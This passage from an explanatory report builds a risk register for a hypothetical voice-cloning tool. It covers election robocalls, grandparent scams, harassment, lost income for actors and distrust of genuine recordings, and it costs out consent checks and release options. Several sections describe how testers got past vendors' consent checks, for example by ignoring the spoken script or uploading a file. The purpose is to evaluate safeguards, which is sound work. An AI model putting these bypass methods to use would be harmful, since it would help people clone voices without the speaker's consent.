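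The political row has a precedent in New Hampshire, where thousands of voters got a call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025. The FCC also made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the call did not change the result, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of it.

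In the same month, a recording spread online in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, and police guarded his home. The school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating, had made the recording with AI. The director later accepted a conviction for disrupting the school, without admitting guilt, and got four months in jail. In 2025, the FBI counted 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mentioned AI, out of 21,557, but the 763 include fake pictures and messages as well as voices.

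Two voice actors sued Lovo, a voice-cloning company, in 2024. They said it had paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings, supposedly for limited internal use, and then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge let their contract claims and some claims under New York law go ahead. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) covers newer cases, in which book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems. These suits show how actors might lose work, but not how much the profession has lost.

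The last row concerns genuine recordings that people no longer believe. In 2023 a state finance minister in India dismissed two leaked recordings of himself as machine-made. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World thought one was authentic but someone might have tampered with the other. Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues tested the tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely calling a scandal fake helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when people had seen it on video. The effect for sound recordings may fall in between.

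The first half of the register lists these scenarios with the company's estimates. The severity numbers are from the five-level scale used earlier for harm to one person.

| Row | Harm scenario | Affected parties | Yearly likelihood before controls | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fraud on relatives | An offender clones a student's voice from a video and asks her grandmother for bail money | Grandmother, student | 100 successful calls, costing $500,000 | Financial 2; 3 if she loses her savings | Many cases; totals do not isolate cloning |
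| 2. Bank identification | A thief plays a customer's cloned voice to the bank's telephone system | Customer, bank | 10 thefts, costing $200,000 | Financial 3, until the bank refunds it | A journalist's test |
| 3. Political call | A candidate's voice tells supporters to stay at home | Candidate, voters, society | 0.2 campaigns of 10,000 calls each | No personal level; nobody can return a lost vote | One prosecuted case |
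| 4. Harassment | A colleague makes a teacher seem to say something racist | Teacher, his family, the school | 40 cases | Dignity 4; bodily 5 if someone acts on a threat | One court case; no count for voices |
| 5. Actors' income | A publisher clones a narrator instead of hiring her again | Narrator | 480 lost jobs at $500, or $240,000 | Financial 2 to 4 | Lawsuits; no income figures |
| 6. Distrust | An official calls a genuine recording a clone | People who need the recording, courts, society | No count; the tool makes about 2% of cloned audio | No personal level; a loss everyone shares | A few cases; survey experiments on text and video |

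### The fraud row in figures

The estimate for row 1 multiplies the three factors of likelihood by the average loss:

**100 offenders × 50 calls a year × 2% success × $5,000 = $500,000 a year**

Suppose the company adds a consent check that stops 80 of the 100 offenders. The other 20 still take $100,000 a year with this tool. If 40 of the 80 switch to another tool that works equally well, they take $200,000 a year with it, so grandparents still lose $300,000 a year.

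The $500,000 total is the inherent risk, the level to which losses would return if the check broke. The company compares the $100,000 total with its limit for acceptable risk, and this is the only total it could hope to test against its own logs and complaints. The $300,000 total shows that the check saves the public $200,000 a year, not $400,000. If the check cost $300,000 a year to run, it would cost more than it saved, but a company that looked only at its own tool would think it worth the money.

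To estimate the marginal risk, suppose that half of the 100 offenders would use another tool if the company never released this one, and that they would take $250,000 a year. Releasing the tool with the check then adds $50,000 a year, and releasing it without the check adds $250,000. The $50,000 may be too high, because the 20 offenders who can defeat the check are probably the most determined. If all of them would have found another tool anyway, releasing this one with the check adds nothing.

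The guess that half would switch could easily be too low, because other tools are cheap and easy to get. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), anyone with an email address can open a Speechify account, and the cheapest plan with voice cloning costs $19 a month. If all 80 offenders switched, the check would save grandparents nothing. It would save them more if competitors had good checks too.

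A real case suggests that the estimate is also too low for professional criminals. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reported charges against 25 Canadians over calls from around Montreal between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. The callers posed as relatives, often arrested grandchildren, and took more than $21 million. That is about $7 million a year, or $280,000 for each person charged, compared with $5,000 for each offender in the illustration. One such ring would take about fourteen times as much a year as all 100 offenders in the row.

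The benefit of a cloning tool to a ring like this is much less clear. The AI Incident Database, which links the case to NBC News' *$21M stolen from hundreds of U.S. retirees in 'grandparent scam,' prosecutors say* (2025), lists it as "allegedly" involving voice cloning. But the calls began well before cheap cloning from short samples reached the public in early 2023, so the callers evidently managed without it at first. The company should split row 1 in two, because a ring has more skill than an amateur, gains less from the tool and is more likely to get past the check.

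### Changing one assumption

Three rows have estimates in dollars, so the company can rank them. The company assumes that the consent check also stops 80 per cent of bank thieves, and that half of those it stops turn to another tool. The check does not protect actors, because a publisher can require a narrator to read the consent statement to get her next job.

The weakest figure in row 1 may be the average loss of $5,000. Quartz (2026) reported that about a million people complained to the FTC about impostors in 2025, and that roughly four in five had lost nothing. The other 200,000 lost $3.5 billion, an average of $17,500 each. That average includes people who emptied their accounts for someone posing as a bank official, so it may be too high for calls from scammers posing as grandchildren. The table shows what would change if $17,500 is the right figure.

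| | Fraud, $5,000 average loss | Fraud, $17,500 average loss | Actors' income | Bank thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent check | $500,000 | $1,750,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| With the check, through this tool | $100,000 | $350,000 | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| With the check, through any tool | $300,000 | $1,050,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

In the check, fraud drops from first place to second if the average loss is $5,000 and the company counts only its own tool, but it stays first at $17,500 however the company counts it. The company should therefore ask banks' fraud teams what victims of these calls usually lose before spending money to refine the other estimates.

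Using the same article's median loss of $700 would put fraud last in all three lines, but multiplying a median by the number of victims gives far too low a total, because it leaves out how much the worst-hit people lost. The 2 per cent success rate can't be derived from the FTC data either. One complaint in five involved a loss, but most people who hang up on a fraudster probably never complain.

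This ranking covers only financial losses, so $500 in lost income for a narrator counts the same as $500 stolen from a pensioner. It also leaves out the row for the harassed teacher, which many people would put first.

### Which controls would hold

Most voice-cloning companies have relied on the user's word that they have the right to clone a voice. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested products from six companies and found, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required the tester to tick a box or make a similar declaration confirming a legal right to the voice. Descript required a spoken consent statement, but the testers found it easy to get round, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse*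 (2025). Resemble AI's safeguards were also somewhat better, but did not always work. Claburn reported in The Register that four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account.

The test is good evidence for rating a tick box as declaratory. It cannot support a figure such as 80 per cent for a better check, because the testers tested only whether they could get through and did not measure how many offenders would give up.

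In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they keep scammers from exploiting their products, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). ElevenLabs has partnered with Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes, as Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports. Detection could help a bank that screens its calls, but a grandmother with an ordinary telephone would benefit only if her phone company used it.

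In July 2026, law students drafted a Consumer Federation of America complaint to state attorneys general and the FTC, alleging that Speechify's safeguards are still very weak. Speechify now shows a script for the speaker to read, but testers found they could say anything, or skip the script by uploading a file. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used it to repeat the New Hampshire message. They also produced a tearful plea to a grandmother for $5,000 bail. No court has ruled on the advocacy group's allegations, but a regulator could check the one about the script in a few minutes by reading out something else.

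OpenAI was far more restrictive from the start. It first used Voice Engine in its own products with ready-made voices, including in ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 (OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*). In March 2024 it announced that a small group of partners was testing voice cloning and that it would not yet release the model widely. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It thought any wide release should include a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

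OpenAI has since turned this kind of voice copying into a product called "Custom Voices". In December 2025 it announced broader access, but only for eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*), and that restriction was still in place in late 2026. OpenAI now requires the speaker to record a set sentence of consent, word for word, and rejects the voice sample if it comes from a different speaker, a comparison that Speechify allegedly does not make. An organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings.

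The remaining weakness is that the sentence is public and never changes, so an impostor could try to play it in a voice cloned with another tool. The imaginary company could instead ask for a random sentence, spoken live, which would be harder to fake in time. That check would still be only partly enforceable, since an abusive husband could force his wife to read the sentence.

OpenAI also lets all its API customers (developers who build on its models) create a new voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent, without a recording or anyone's consent. This is close to safe design, because a developer who only wants a pleasant voice for an app doesn't have to copy a real one. The instructions forbid requests to imitate a named person, but by itself that rule only states the ban and does not enforce it.

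People outside the company operate some of the best controls. In 2024, OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice identification. Phasing it out would remove row 2, whichever tool a thief used. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion explains that a familiar voice lowers people's defences, and recommends that families agree on a secret word. This would work against clones from any tool, so it could reduce the $300,000 as well as the $100,000. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for the word, and the company cannot count on families to agree on one.

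The second half of the register records the controls and what they leave. In a real one, each owner would also have a name.

| Row | Main controls | Enforceability | Yearly likelihood after controls | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fraud on relatives | Live consent check | Partly enforceable | $100,000 through this tool; $300,000 through any tool | Head of product | After three months, or on the first report |
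| 2. Bank identification | Consent check; banks drop voice identification | Partly enforceable; the second is up to each bank | 2 thefts, costing $40,000 | Head of security | When a large bank changes its system |
| 3. Political call | No-go list; consent check | Partly enforceable; the list will miss many local candidates | 0.04 campaigns, or one in 25 years | Head of policy | Two months before each national election |
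| 4. Harassment | Consent check; tracing for victims within 24 hours | Partly enforceable; fails if an abuser forces the victim to consent | 8 cases | Head of user safety | On the first report |
| 5. Actors' income | Contract terms limiting each clone to one named project | Declaratory, unless the company checks projects | $240,000, unchanged | Head of legal affairs | After six months, with an actors' union |
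| 6. Distrust | Watermark with a free public checker | Partly enforceable; covers only this tool's audio | Almost unchanged | Chief executive | Every year |

The watermark in row 6 only helps identify clones made with this tool. If whoever cloned the Baltimore principal's voice had used it, the checker could have cleared the principal within minutes. But a missing watermark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, because a clone from another tool might not have one either.

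### Three ways to release the tool

Suppose the company decided in advance that losses from fraud on relatives through its tool must not exceed $150,000 a year. It could let anyone clone a voice after ticking a box, open the tool to the public with the live consent check, or restrict cloning to vetted organisations and offer everyone else voices made from descriptions. The table is based on the assumptions that two of the 100 offenders would get in through a vetted organisation and that half of those kept out would use another tool.

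| Release | Fraud through this tool | Fraud through any tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tick box | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Live consent check | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Vetted organisations | $10,000 | $255,000 |
| No release | $0 | $250,000 |

The register does not support the tick box, which would allow more than three times the limit. The company could argue that offenders already have other tools, and the last line partly supports this. But the release would still add $250,000 a year, and publishing the model's weights would be worse.

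The public release with a consent check looks acceptable at $100,000, but that figure assumes the check stops 80 per cent of offenders, which is still a guess. The check must stop at least 70 per cent to meet the limit. Suppose the company pays 50 outsiders to try to clone a volunteer's voice without the volunteer's help, and the check defeats 40 of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent, so the release would not pass because the low end is below 70. If 200 people took part and the check again stopped 80 per cent, the low end would rise to 74 per cent and the release would pass. But if the average loss is $17,500, the check would have to stop more than 91 per cent. The register therefore supports waiting for a larger test and for the banks' figures.

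The company can justify a release to vetted organisations now. Even with the higher average loss, fraud through the tool would total $35,000 a year, which is within the limit. A hospital could vouch for a patient who cannot read a consent sentence. The main drawback is that vetting would exclude people who are losing their speech and have no connection with an approved hospital. Vetting would save grandparents only $45,000 a year more than the consent check, so excluding those people would be hard to defend if the check passes its test.

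Vetting does not reduce the harm in row 5, and could make it worse, because the publishers and studios that might replace actors are established organisations that would pass. The company could start with hospitals and disability services, and admit studios only once it has staff to confirm with each actor which project the clone is for and what the studio will pay.
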